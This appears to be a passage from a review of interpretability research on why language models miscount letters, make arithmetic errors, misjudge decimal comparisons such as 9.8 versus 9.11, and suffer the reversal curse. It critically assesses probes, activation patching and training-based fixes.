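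A less ambitious remedy is to have the model write a short program that counts the letters. The program handles each character separately, so the model doesn't have to count internally or know which characters its tokens contain. *StringLLM* (2024) reports that fine-tuning three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters raised their accuracy on string tasks by 39 to 57 percentage points when they answered by writing programs. Their average scores on general benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points. Any repair based on a model's internal mechanisms should be compared with this method.

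### Letter counts inside the model

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that models often compute the right count and then fail to output it. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models had to give it immediately. Most did little better than guessing. Before instruction tuning, the Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models gave the three answers about equally often.

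The researchers trained linear probes to read how many times a particular letter occurred, and tested them on unseen words. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on individual tokens were more than 90% accurate in the early layers. Accuracy was still above 80% at the last token of the word, but it was below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to get lost. The probes could still find the right count in many cases where the model answered wrongly.

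Using the logit lens, the researchers saw the probability of the correct answer fall in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-3B. They estimate that the attention heads in the final layer lowered it by about 9 percentage points, and the last two MLP layers by another 4 and 8 points. They call these components a negative circuit that suppresses the correct count. With activation patching, they found no attention head that specialised in carrying letter information to the end of the prompt.

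The probes may overstate what these models compute. If a vector contains separate traces of the letters in a word, a linear probe can learn to add them up, even if the model never does. Each probe also covered only one letter, whereas the model has to identify which letter the question is about.

The late components may not be suppressing a count either. Datta and colleagues looked for suppression in questions the model got wrong. If a model always answers 1, a component that favours 1 will seem to suppress the right answer in all of these questions. The same difficulty arises whenever an error is explained as a competition between mechanisms. Removing the components would help distinguish the two possibilities, because a suppressed count should then reappear. Datta and colleagues leave attempts to reduce the errors for future work.

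### Removing the layer that writes the wrong count

Venkatesh (2026) tried removing a component in a study of a related failure, *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*. The models had to count how many times "apple" occurred in a list containing only that word. Each "apple" was a single token, so tokenization didn't obscure the items to be counted. Given ten apples separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

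In the smaller Llama model, the wrong answer appeared at MLP layer 14. For every tested list with 8 to 15 apples, the logit lens favoured 12 just before this layer and 8 just after it. Venkatesh calls this a routing failure, meaning that the model has the right count but a later computation keeps it from reaching the output.

The layer clearly influences the output, but it isn't simply covering up a correct answer, because removing its output never produced the right count. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 apples, and it answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15. For a list of 8, where its usual answer happened to be right, it now answered 7.

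Llama-3.2-3B gave better results. Venkatesh replaced the output of one late MLP layer with its average over lists of ten different words. The model then counted correctly for lists of 8, 9 and 11 apples, but not for 10, 12 or 15. It counted the original list of ten correctly without any internal edit when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples instead of spaces.

The models also may not have had the right count to begin with. Venkatesh's probes read it almost perfectly from the first layer onward, but they relied on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repeated words. The count in these prompts equaled the length of the list, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting that length, which a model might represent without counting anything.

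### Repairing the digit outputs

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) proposes that counting errors arise in the connection between the model's internal count and its output. In the main experiments, Garcia asked Qwen3-8B how many times a particular thing, such as a cat, appeared in a passage that also mentioned similar things. Linear probes could read the count from the model's activations almost perfectly. But even among the digits 1 to 9 alone, the model's top choice was right only 13.7% of the time.

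Each digit's logit depends on its own row in the output matrix $W_U$. Suppose that the model stores the count along a direction $u$ of length one. Moving the final vector a distance $c$ along $u$ changes the logit of digit $k$ by

$$\Delta z_k = c\,\|W_U[k]\|\cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between $u$ and the digit's row. If the two are at right angles, $\cos\theta_k$ is zero and the stored count has no effect on that digit's score. Garcia found that the average size of this cosine was at most 0.032 in every layer, about what one would expect from random directions. For a probe that read the word the model was about to output, it was 0.115.

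A small cosine in an early layer may be harmless, because later layers can convert the information into a form the output matrix can use. Garcia therefore tried two repairs. One retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9. The other left those rows unchanged and trained small adjustments to the matrices that produce each attention head's queries and the vectors it copies.

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Only digits considered | Free generation |
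|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Nine output rows retrained | 60.7% | 0% |
| Part of attention retrained | 96.0% | 83.1% |

(The 83.1% is an average over five training runs that mixed this task with letter counting and addition. In three runs on this task alone, accuracy was between 94.5% and 97.0%.)

The repaired model scored 0% when it could write freely, which suggests that the digit rows were not the only obstacle. That score is partly an effect of format, because the model tended to start with a phrase such as "Let's see", and changing the digit rows does little to prevent that. When Garcia forced the repaired model to write a digit, it was right 59.2% of the time, so the new rows could often decode the count.

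Retraining attention worked even though the digit rows stayed the same, so the original rows could produce the right digit once the earlier layers supplied the count in a suitable form. At the last layer, the correct digit's median rank among all tokens improved from about 56,000th to first. Garcia concludes that the problem involves both the output rows and the way attention passes the count along, and recommends repairing it in attention.

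Another of Garcia's experiments makes it doubtful that the fault was specifically in attention. In a single run on the same task, retraining only the MLP layers gave 96.0% accuracy in free generation, while retraining only the recommended attention matrices gave 63.5%. Garcia attributes the MLP result to a general increase in capacity. But if training on counting examples works in several parts of the network, success in one part is weak evidence that the fault was there. The experiments do support the more limited diagnosis that the model holds information about the count and can learn to use it with a little training.

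The failure also depended heavily on the prompt format. In its usual chat format, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, Qwen3-8B got 91% of the counts right without any repair. Installing digit rows trained on the artificial prompts lowered its accuracy to 45.6%. The nine-row repair is therefore not a fix, and Garcia presents it only as a diagnostic tool.

Letter counting remained harder. Retraining the nine rows raised accuracy from 49.3% to 98.0% when only digits were considered. In free generation, accuracy reached only 51.2% after retraining attention.

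### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens are a different problem. They make a model behave strangely because it barely learned them. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to them in early 2023, after noticing odd tokens while studying how GPT models' token vectors cluster. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat it, the model answered "distribute". Other glitch tokens produced evasions or insults.

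SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of a participant in a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. The name evidently occurred often enough in the text used to build the tokenizer to get its own token, but rarely or never in the text used to train the models. Training adjusts a token's input vector using the passages that contain the token. If no passages contain it, the vector stays close to its random starting value or shrinks toward zero, and the later layers never learn to process it.

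Undertrained tokens also leave a trace in the output matrix. When the correct next token is $y$, the gradient of the training loss for the row of token $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_U[t]} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to $t$, $h$ is the final vector, and $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 if $t$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, every update pushes the row away from $h$. All unused tokens receive similar pushes, so their rows tend to end up close together.

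In their 2024 paper *Fishing for Magikarp*, Sander Land and Max Bartolo automated the search for undertrained tokens. Depending on the model, they looked either for tokens whose rows in the output matrix were close to those of known unused tokens, or for tokens with unusually small input embeddings. They then asked each model to repeat the suspicious tokens, and counted failure as confirmation. They found undertrained tokens in a wide range of models. In a model with public training data, their search scores also closely tracked how often each token had occurred during training.

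Developers can do the same check after a small trial run, before they pay for full training. They can then remove the affected tokens or rebuild the tokenizer on text that matches the model's training data. GPT-4's tokenizer splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into several more ordinary tokens, so that failure no longer arises. Unlike the explanations of miscounting, this diagnosis let researchers predict which untried inputs would fail. It also concerned individual token vectors, so they could check a whole vocabulary without first working out a circuit.

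## Arithmetic errors and the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11

Arithmetic is a good test of whether an explanation can predict new failures, because researchers can generate thousands of problems and check every answer automatically. It also has familiar correct procedures, such as adding the units, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Language models that answer a sum without writing out any steps seem to do something quite different.

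### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two main paths working in parallel. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features that respond to numbers close to 36 and 59 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which in turn activates "the sum ends in 5". The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

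As a simplified account of how errors could arise, suppose the model picks the number closest to the first path's estimate that ends in the second path's digit. If that digit is 5, any estimate between 90 and 100 gives 95, so the first path can be off by almost 5 without changing the answer. If the estimate were 88, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be ten too low. If the estimate were fine but the second path produced a 4, the answer would be 94. The type of error therefore suggests which path failed.

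Anthropic's researchers deliberately caused errors in the second path. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The two-path account correctly predicts the general form of both errors, but the exact digit of only the first.

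The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text with no explicit sum. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering began after 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature's label is accurate, since the edit produced a specific new number in a different setting.

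When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph for that conversation showed the same two paths as before. Asking a model how it reached a wrong sum is therefore not a reliable way to find the cause.

### A bag of heuristics

Each path combines many smaller rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found such rules in individual neurons, the units that make up an MLP layer. They studied four open models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the minus sign to the last position. At that position, neurons from about layer 16 onward raise the logits of possible answers. One neuron activates when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond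 to simpler patterns, such as an even first number.

If neuron $n$ has activation $a_n$ and writes the vector $v_n$, its direct support for an answer $r$ is $a_n\,(v_n \cdot W_U[r])$, ignoring the final rescaling. Each neuron adds a little support to a set of numbers, and 158 gets the most total support because it belongs to many of those sets, so no single neuron has to identify it as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

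About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour, and the researchers matched 91% of them to a recognisable rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because several rules support each answer.

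Nikankin and colleagues' explanation of errors is weaker. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. The neurons did give slightly less total support to the correct answer on those problems, but this nearly restates the error, because a correct answer that the model doesn't choose is likely to have had too little support. They suspect that steering will not improve arithmetic much and that improvement may require changes to training or design.

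*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) tested whether a model uses the same neurons for arithmetic when the problem is written in a different format. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of a set of multiplications written as symbols, 97% written as Python code and 65% written as word problems. The study ranked the neurons separately for each format and found a core set shared by all three. Removing this core badly damaged arithmetic in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

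They then took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. The shared neurons did not always play the same role in each format. On average, only 30.6% matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, although most matched at least some of the same ones.

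Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format mostly reflect different activity in the same circuit. The controls support the claim that these neurons matter, but they are weaker evidence about why the model failed. The copied activations come from late layers of a run that was already producing the right answer, so the edit partly supplies that answer. The original fault could be much earlier, for example in how the model reads a word problem. The edit also can't serve as a fix, because it requires a successful run to copy from.

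### Carries and multiplication

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that frontier reasoning models make other errors with longer numbers. They misalign digits because of how tokens group them, which makes the accuracy of GPT models rise and fall as the numbers get longer. They also make mistakes with carries.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain carry errors by proposing that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. If $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right of column $p$, the quantity the model has to estimate is

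$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}.$$

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so for the hundreds column $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. A small error in the estimate would not change the carry here, but if $\Phi$ were 1.98, a slight overestimate would produce a carry of 2 and a digit that is one too high.

As this account predicts, errors clustered where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number. Probes of the model's vectors could read the column sum and the carry separately, often correctly even when the written digit was wrong. Wen and colleagues checked the two readings against each other as the model wrote its answer, and recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy. A calculator would still be more reliable, but few explanations of known failures have both predicted errors and helped to correct them.

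The account did not extend to multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications. For two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the best version of the carry model fitted the errors worse than a constant error rate did.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Chance would give about 44%, since four of the nine possible wrong digits match. In the highest columns, most errors were off by one, and wrong answers differed from the true product by 1.1% on average. These results would make sense if the model tracks a number's approximate size and each digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

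But the effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68 to 70%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. The smaller Qwen3.5 model was also more accurate overall, so a stronger pattern does not correlate with better arithmetic. Bolton and colleagues looked only at the models' answers and left tests of the internals to future work, so their proposed mechanism is still an after-the-fact explanation.

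### Checking a sum before computing it

A model can also miss a mistake in a sum that it could do correctly itself. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gave four small models simple word problems with worked solutions and had them classify each solution as valid or invalid. Some solutions had a mistake in one place, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models usually detected these mistakes, with average accuracy from about 60% to 99%.

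To detect errors, the models relied on "consistency heads", attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of two numbers match. Comparing the 16 with the 13 reveals an error without requiring addition. If this is all the models do, they should miss a mistake that appears twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." As predicted, Qwen2.5-1.5B judged only 12.4% of these cases correctly, even though it could compute every sum.

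The reason seems to be that the correct sum becomes available too late for the check. Linear probes could decode the sum only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had already compared the numbers, and information moves only upward through the layers at each token.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this by taking the vector from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated sum and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit. This model reads each digit as a separate token, so at the "1" of "16" it is already predicting the next digit, which should be 3. The edit therefore gives the early layers the expected 3 along with the written 6. It improved accuracy on repeated mistakes by around 81%, and accuracy on mistakes in the equation alone did not fall much.

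A general push toward calling solutions invalid could not have achieved this, because the model got credit only when it judged both a wrong solution and the matching right one correctly. The edit was also based on an earlier explanation of which information was missing and where it was needed, which makes it better evidence than an edit found by trying many components. However, it covers only sums of two single-digit numbers. A model can also give its early layers access to the result by writing the sum out again.

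### Bible verses and even-numbered heads

Researchers have offered several explanations of why some models rank 9.11 above 9.8, the simplest of which concerns tokens. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a similar error, the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the model comparing the last tokens, 11 and 9, as if they were whole numbers.

In 2024 Transluce used its inspection tool to look for neurons behind the error in Llama-3.1-8B. Two groups stood out, one associated with Bible verses and the other with the attacks of September 11. Both could plausibly cause the mistake if the model partly treats the numbers as verses or dates, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8. Switching off the verse neurons raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

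Sandoval, at New York University, instead compared two layouts of the question, a "Q: … A:" form that the model got wrong and a plainer one ending in "Answer:" that it got right. When Sandoval copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful run into the failing one, the model answered correctly. Any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads were enough, but seven were too few, and no set of odd-numbered heads worked.

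Some of the controls were good. Copying attention output in layer 9 or 11 did not help, nor did copying the MLP output in layer 10. Copying in the opposite direction made the model fail in the plain layout. Sandoval also tested and rejected the explanation that the failure came from layout-marking tokens having a larger share of layer 10's attention output. Their share was 75.6% in the failing format and 59.4% in the working one, but changing it between 40% and 60% made no difference.

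Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but these amount to a single observation because they repeated one prompt at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its top-scoring token. The tests on other numbers are more informative. The third column of the table gives the answer that would result from comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers. Reading the numbers as Bible verses would give the same order.

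| Numbers | Answer in "Q: … A:" format | Whole-number or verse reading | September 11 reading | After copying the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | wrong | no error expected | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | wrong | no error expected | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | wrong | no error expected | not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | wrong | wrong | no error expected | still wrong |

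In these results the error appears twice and the repair works once, whereas Sandoval describes the repair as working whenever the error appears. None of the proposed readings fits all five rows, although a reading might make the wrong answer more likely without always producing it.

The division into even and odd heads also needs more support. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, and renumbering the heads along with their weights would not change the model's output, so there is no obvious reason for training to give the even heads a special role. Sandoval describes testing every combination of heads within each group 50 times, which would take more than six million runs. That is hard to reconcile with the stated computing time of four to five hours on one graphics processor. Testing sets that mix even and odd heads would have been a useful comparison.

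NYU Tandon's announcement, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, claims a 60% improvement in accuracy, but in the study 60% is the share of the attention pattern that has to be replaced for the repair to work. The announcement also says the repair does not affect overall performance, but Sandoval's experiments were about comparing decimals. Since the repair copies from a run with a better-worded question, a user could get the same benefit by rewording the question.

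### Whether both accounts can be true

The two accounts could both be true. The layout of the question could change what attention heads in layer 10 pass to later MLP layers, which could make the verse neurons activate more strongly. Transluce would then have found a later step in the same process.

Sandoval's measurements give some reason to doubt this. Sandoval used Transluce's tool to identify neurons that respond to "9.11" and compared their activity in a working and a failing layout. The most active neuron barely changed, from 1.68 to 1.80. Attempts to correct the answer by steering eight suspect neurons all failed. Neurons like these probably don't explain why the layout matters, but they could still push the model toward the wrong answer in both layouts, with enough effect to change the answer in only one.

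Researchers could settle the question with a combined edit that copies the layer 10 heads from the successful run while holding the verse neurons at their values from the failing run. If the answer stayed wrong, that would mean the heads affect it only through those neurons, whereas a right answer would mean they can also affect it another way. Paraselli and colleagues used this kind of edit to show how a false statement switches off a model's recall of facts.

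### What a working edit can confirm

Even a repair that always works would not prove the explanation offered for the error. If the logit of the wrong answer is 0.5 higher than that of the right one, any edit that shifts the difference by more than 0.5 toward the right answer will correct the error, whether it removes the original cause or strengthens something unrelated. Garcia's experiments on counting showed the same problem, since retraining the attention layers and retraining the MLP layers both worked.

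If switching off random neurons does nothing and switching off the verse neurons corrects many answers, then the verse neurons clearly affect the comparison. But this control doesn't show that they do so by making the model read decimals as Bible verses. They were labeled from the texts that activate them most, but they might respond to any pair of numbers separated by punctuation, including section headings and software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.8. To test the label, researchers would need numbers that could be version numbers but not verses.

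A question about which of two decimals is larger has only two sensible answers, so an edit that disturbs the model's preference but leaves its grammar intact has a fair chance of looking like a repair. An edit is much less likely to change 1995 to 1998 by accident, because the account of the addition features predicted one last digit out of ten. The most convincing edits in arithmetic are therefore often those that produce a wrong answer predicted in advance.

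Developers who only want better comparisons may not need to decide between these explanations. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models were right only 50 to 70% of the time, although linear probes could read the correct comparison from their vectors fairly accurately. For most models, fine-tuning that also rewarded making the comparison easy for a probe to read gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning. The method uses information inside the model but does not identify a neuron or attention head responsible for the error.

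## The reversal curse and its origin in training

When a model miscounts letters or gets a sum wrong, researchers can sometimes find the right answer inside it. With the reversal curse, the right answer may not be there, because training never built the connection that would produce it. Most fixes changed how models learn, and researchers looked inside the repaired models only later.

### Invented facts and celebrities' parents

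Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave the failure its name and a strict definition. Suppose a model learns from sentences in which a name $n$ comes before a description $d$, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model shows the reversal curse if, given the description, it finds the right name no more likely than a random name $n_r$:

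$$P(n \mid d) \le P(n_r \mid d).$$

This is a stronger claim than saying the model answers wrongly, because a model could answer wrongly and still assign the right answer a higher probability than a random one.

Berglund and colleagues invented people and descriptions so that none of the facts could be in a model's pretraining data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. The table gives the accuracy on new questions of the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters.

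| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is lower partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The right name was not significantly more probable than a random one in any of twelve training runs across four sizes of GPT-3. The training data also included other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements are reversible, but this did not help.

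"The Reversal Curse" also tested real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 could name a parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent from each pair and asked for the child, it named the child for only 33%, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with invented facts, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, although Llama models without that kind of training were also much better at naming parents than children.

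The failure appears only when the model has to recall the fact from training. When the prompt contained the forward statement and three worked examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model reversed at least 96% of the facts, and the larger models reversed all of them.

### What a training step changes

A language model learns by predicting each token from the tokens before it. Given "Alice's husband is Bob", training adjusts the weights so that "Alice's husband is" makes "Bob" more probable. The model also has to predict "Alice", but it does so without "Bob" as input, because "Bob" comes later. The update therefore does not depend on how well the model predicts "Alice" from "Bob". Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" and suggest that it may add information about Bob to the model's representation of Alice, but not the other way round.

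Interpretability research had already provided some hints of the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues cite studies suggesting that MLP layers store facts as directed pairs, in which a key retrieves a value. They also cite an editing method that changed facts in only one direction.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved what happens in a transformer with one layer, where a single matrix $W$ converts the words the model reads into logits. A simplified version with two facts shows the idea. Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dave. The columns stand for the name the model reads and the rows for the name it might answer, both in the order Alice, Carol, Bob, Dave:

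$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&x&0\\ 0&0&0&x\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1s in the lower left encode the forward facts, so reading "Alice" adds 1 to the logit of "Bob". Reversal depends on the upper right block, where reading "Bob" adds $x$ to the logit of "Alice". The forward facts are correct for any $x$, so they don't determine its value. In this kind of model, gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Here that sum is $2 + 2|x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$. Alice and Carol then get the same logit when the model is asked for Bob's wife. The word "wife" can favour both women over both men, but it cannot help the model choose between Alice and Carol.

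The theorem relies on strong simplifications, including fixed attention and exactly opposite vectors for "husband" and "wife". But when Ma and colleagues trained one-layer models on ten pairs, the weights matched the prediction.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the main obstacle to reversal was the order of the names, rather than a failure to understand inverse relations. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, they trained models from scratch on made-up families. After reading "A is the father of B", the models could answer "Who is the son of A?" with over 95% accuracy in the best training conditions. That question requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in their original order. Accuracy dropped substantially when the models had to produce the names in the opposite order.

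### The same person in two roles

Training on a fact in one order doesn't train the weights needed to recall it in reverse. This explains why a model doesn't learn the reverse from that fact alone, but it doesn't fully explain why a model that sees many other facts in both orders fails to learn a general rule. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) propose that the model fails because it represents the same person differently in different roles.

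Wang and Sun first represented each person in their training data with a single vector instead of a name made of tokens. The data contained some facts in both directions and others in only one. Tested on the missing directions, standard transformers achieved a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first. When Wang and Sun gave each person a two-token name, accuracy was 0%.

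In cognitive science, the binding problem is the question of how a brain or network joins scattered information into one concept. A transformer represents Bob as a subject in its lower layers, after reading the tokens of his name, and as a possible answer in its upper layers, before outputting those tokens. These roles are Bob's column and Bob's row in the two-fact matrix, and training does not link them. If the two representations don't match, what the model learns about Bob in one role is not available in the other.

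Wang and Sun also think that similar names interfere with each other during learning. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the neuron activations from which an MLP layer builds its representations $a$ and $b$ of two people, a training step of size $\eta$ on the loss $L$ changes the first by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

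The last term is an unwanted change that comes from learning about the other person, and it grows as the activations overlap.

To test both ideas, they built a model that predicts the vector of the next concept rather than the tokens of its name. It learned to reverse facts, but did worse when more people shared parts of their names. Special memory layers that keep names apart improved it considerably. Adding those layers to a standard transformer did not help, which suggests that the mismatch between roles is the main obstacle. The design is still far from a general remedy, because its builders have to know in advance where in the network concepts form, and the memory layers would cause problems if one person had two names.

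### Reversed text, hidden words and identity sentences

The most direct fix is to train on text in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reversed the order of words in each training passage but kept names intact, so that a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "Cruise". The reversed text acts as something like a second language for the model. On a toy task with five-word names, reversing all the words, including those within names, gave 2% accuracy, while keeping names intact gave 100%. Cutting the text into random segments and reversing their order also worked when the segments could be long enough to contain a whole name.

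Another approach changes the training objective. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GLM models, which can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in a hidden stretch of text from the words on both sides (blank infilling). To fill in a name at the start of a sentence, the model has to predict it from the description that follows. After training on the same facts, the models scored 0% on reversed questions with next-token prediction, but 88% and 74% with blank infilling. This is good evidence that the objective matters, since little else changed. A version of the method for Llama models raised their accuracy by about 70 points.

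Ma and colleagues instead added sentences that map each name to itself, which they call an identity bridge. In the two-fact example, these put ones on the diagonal:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&x&0\\ 0&1&0&x\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $x$ up to 1, the nuclear norm is now $2\sqrt{x^2 - 2x + 5}$. It is about 4.47 at $x = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 4 at $x = 1$, so the same tendency that kept the reversal block empty now fills it. Reading "Bob" supports both "Alice" and "Bob", and the word "wife" determines which one the model outputs.

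The table compares these methods on reversed questions. The last two rows use different data from the others, so only large differences mean much.

| Change to training | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed text, names intact (Golovneva and colleagues) | Llama-2 7B | 0% | 89.7% |
| Reversed random segments (Golovneva and colleagues) | Llama-2 7B | 0% | 99.0% |
| Blank infilling (Lv and colleagues) | GLM-2B | 0% | 88.0% |
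| Blank infilling (Lv and colleagues) | GLM-10B | 0% | 74.0% |
| Identity bridge, husbands and wives (Ma and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B | about 0% | about 50% |
| Masked copy before each sentence, invented celebrities | Gemma-3 4B | about 0% | 45.0% |

(The masked-copy result comes from a 2026 study of what repaired models store, described below.)

Reverse training works very well for a small set of new facts, but the evidence is weaker for what a model learns from the web. Golovneva and colleagues also trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary and reversed text. Its accuracy at naming a celebrity when given the celebrity's parent rose only from 0.9% to 3.6%. Its average score on standard benchmarks was 47.6, compared with 49.4 for an ordinary model that used the same computing power on twice as much original text.

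The identity bridge also depends heavily on details that the theorem leaves out. It reached nearly 100% accuracy when the names were one-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long. Sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. Ma and colleagues had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", so whoever prepares the data must know the inverse of every relation. The model also learned to copy the name in the question as a shortcut, so it sometimes answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

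Researchers developed these methods without needing to trace a circuit. They asked which predictions the training data and objective encourage and, for the identity bridge, proved a result about the resulting weights.

### What the repaired models store

A model that answers in both directions might have learned one fact that it can use either way, or two separate facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internals of repaired models to find out which. They studied BERT-style models, which fill in hidden words using context on both sides, and ordinary left-to-right models that were given each sentence twice, first with some words masked and then in full.

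In the first experiment, training never hid the first name in a fact, but the models could still practise predicting the relation and the second name. Reversal accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where this test was possible, including one where it had been 100%. So the model has to practise predicting the name that answers the reversed question, and having context on both sides is not enough.

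Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the vectors in the MLP layers when the models were about to answer a forward question and its reverse. If both questions drew on one stored fact, their vectors should have been closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts, but they remained far apart. The researchers also subtracted the reverse vector from the forward one and trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. In the left-to-right models, the probe could not tell a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. In the BERT-style models, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same person.

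Both results suggest that the models store the two directions as separate entries. The results aren't conclusive, because a linear probe would miss a nonlinear connection between the entries. The vectors also come from moments when the models are about to write different names, so the vectors would probably differ somewhat even if the models had stored only one fact.

Work on masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in hidden tokens in any order, supports a similar conclusion. These models suffer less from the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that they learn from context on both sides, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in it. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to recover A from a B on its right, but to complete the reversed statement "B is A", it must recover A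 from a B on its left.

In a one-layer model, the support that a B at position $j$ gives to the answer A at position $i$ can be written as $\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$. The weight $Y_{A,B}$ stores how strongly B suggests A, wherever B appears. The attention $\alpha_{i,j}$ depends on position and scales that support. Training on one word order strengthens $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same weight for the other order if attention still reaches B.

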